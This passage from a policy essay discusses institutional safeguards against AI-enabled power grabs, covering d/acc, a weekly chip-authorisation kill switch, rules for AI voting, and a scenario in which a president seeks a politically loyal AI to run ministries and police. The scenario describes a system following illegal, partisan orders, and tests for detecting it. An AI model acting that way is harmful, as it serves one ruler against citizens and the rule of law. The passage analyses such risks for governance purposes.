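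Overlap also leads institutions to compete over jurisdiction. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many promised to investigate AI companies. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. This rivalry could waste time, but it also means a company or a president would have to win over several committees rather than one.

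Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a third design in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "d" stands mainly for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Society would speed up the development of technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably without a central authority to decide who deserves protection. Typical examples are clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information.

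Defensive technologies such as air filters and encrypted phones keep working when an enforcer is captured, because a president who can dismiss an inspector can't easily disable millions of devices. They are much less useful against a ruler who already controls the army. Some can also be used for repression; for example, a drone that guards a border could be used to follow a protester.

Buterin later suggested a stronger measure in case such defences and legal liability were not enough. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could withhold them to shut down only a rival's data centres, as a government might with Dickens's kill switch. But stopping every large data centre at once would be so costly that the bodies might hesitate even in a real emergency.

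Overlapping institutions are the most useful of the three designs against a ruler or an executive who wants to seize power, because they can stop him before he controls the machines. D/acc is better suited to defending against criminals and terrorists, whom no constitution will restrain.

### Elections if AIs could vote

All these institutions ultimately depend on elections, and Goldstein and Salib consider what would happen if AIs could vote. If each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power would win, because an owner could make thousands of voters in an afternoon, all with the owner's opinions. Human voters take years to raise, and their parents can't determine their politics in detail.

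Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny the vote to AIs that obey a particular person, because their votes would only duplicate that person's. For AIs with preferences of their own, it could limit their combined share of the vote, restrict copying or require random political variation among copies. It could also require developers to give new AIs basic liberal values. Many of these rules would belong in a constitution, so that a temporary majority could not change them to win the next election.

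Limiting the AIs' share of the vote would not be enough. Suppose 1,000,000 people vote and the AIs get at most 10% of the total, or about 111,000 votes. If one company controls all the AI votes, it can still reverse a result of 55% to 45% among the human voters. Random variation would largely prevent this by splitting the AI votes between the candidates, but somebody would have to certify that the variation was random.

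Requiring AIs to hold liberal values before they can vote is harder to defend. No liberal state demands this of human citizens, and a government that could specify new voters' opinions might soon prefer opinions that favoured it. Until outsiders can tell an AI's own preferences from its owner's, the safest rule is to give AIs no vote. Goldstein and Salib note that the right answer also depends on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, and excluding them could be unjust if they do.

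### If a government asks for a loyal system

Suppose a president, like the one in Davidson's scenario, asks the country's dominant AI developer for a system that will run ministries, direct police investigations and follow his instructions even when they break the law. He says officials have been sabotaging the programme voters chose. He has a point, since an elected government is entitled to have its lawful policies carried out even if officials dislike them.

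An AI system used by a government should follow a new administration's policies without serving its party. To check this, testers could order the system to investigate the tax returns of the president's critics, then give the same order about the opposition leader's critics. A law-following system should refuse both orders if there are no legal grounds for them. A system that obeys only the first is serving the president's personal interests rather than the office.

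Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord would clearly prevent the sale. California's law covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The accord's auditors would check whether the developer's controls work as intended, but a loyal system would be working as its buyer and maker intended. A federal court might still stop particular abuses, and Congress could refuse to pay.

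The developer could also refuse a government's request for a politically loyal system. Davidson and colleagues favour contracts that restrict how governments use AI, because a government can't change a contract's terms on its own. But the government can stop doing business with the company, as the US government did with Anthropic in February 2026. The developer's staff could then tell journalists about the request, though SB 53 might not protect them, because a politically loyal system does not clearly count as a catastrophic danger under that law.

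More competition among suppliers would not necessarily help. If each supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing a president's request, he has a 20% chance of getting the system he wants from a single supplier, but about a 49% chance if he can choose among three. If the law instead required three suppliers to build systems that checked one another, all three would have to agree, and his chance would fall below 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Davidson and colleagues want military AI to come from several suppliers instead of whichever one the government prefers.

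An open-weight alternative would make a refusal less effective, because the president's own staff could retrain a downloaded model to do this work. But courts could use the same model to examine the ministries' decisions, and state governments could use it instead of buying the president's version.

A law aimed at the buyer would work in either case. It would forbid any agency to use AI for such work, whatever the source of the weights, until independent testers had shown that the system refused illegal and partisan orders. Congress would fund the testers and appoint some of them, and courts could overturn decisions made by an untested system. The president might ignore Congress and the courts, but as long as people still run the ministries and the police, he would need thousands of them to ignore the law too.
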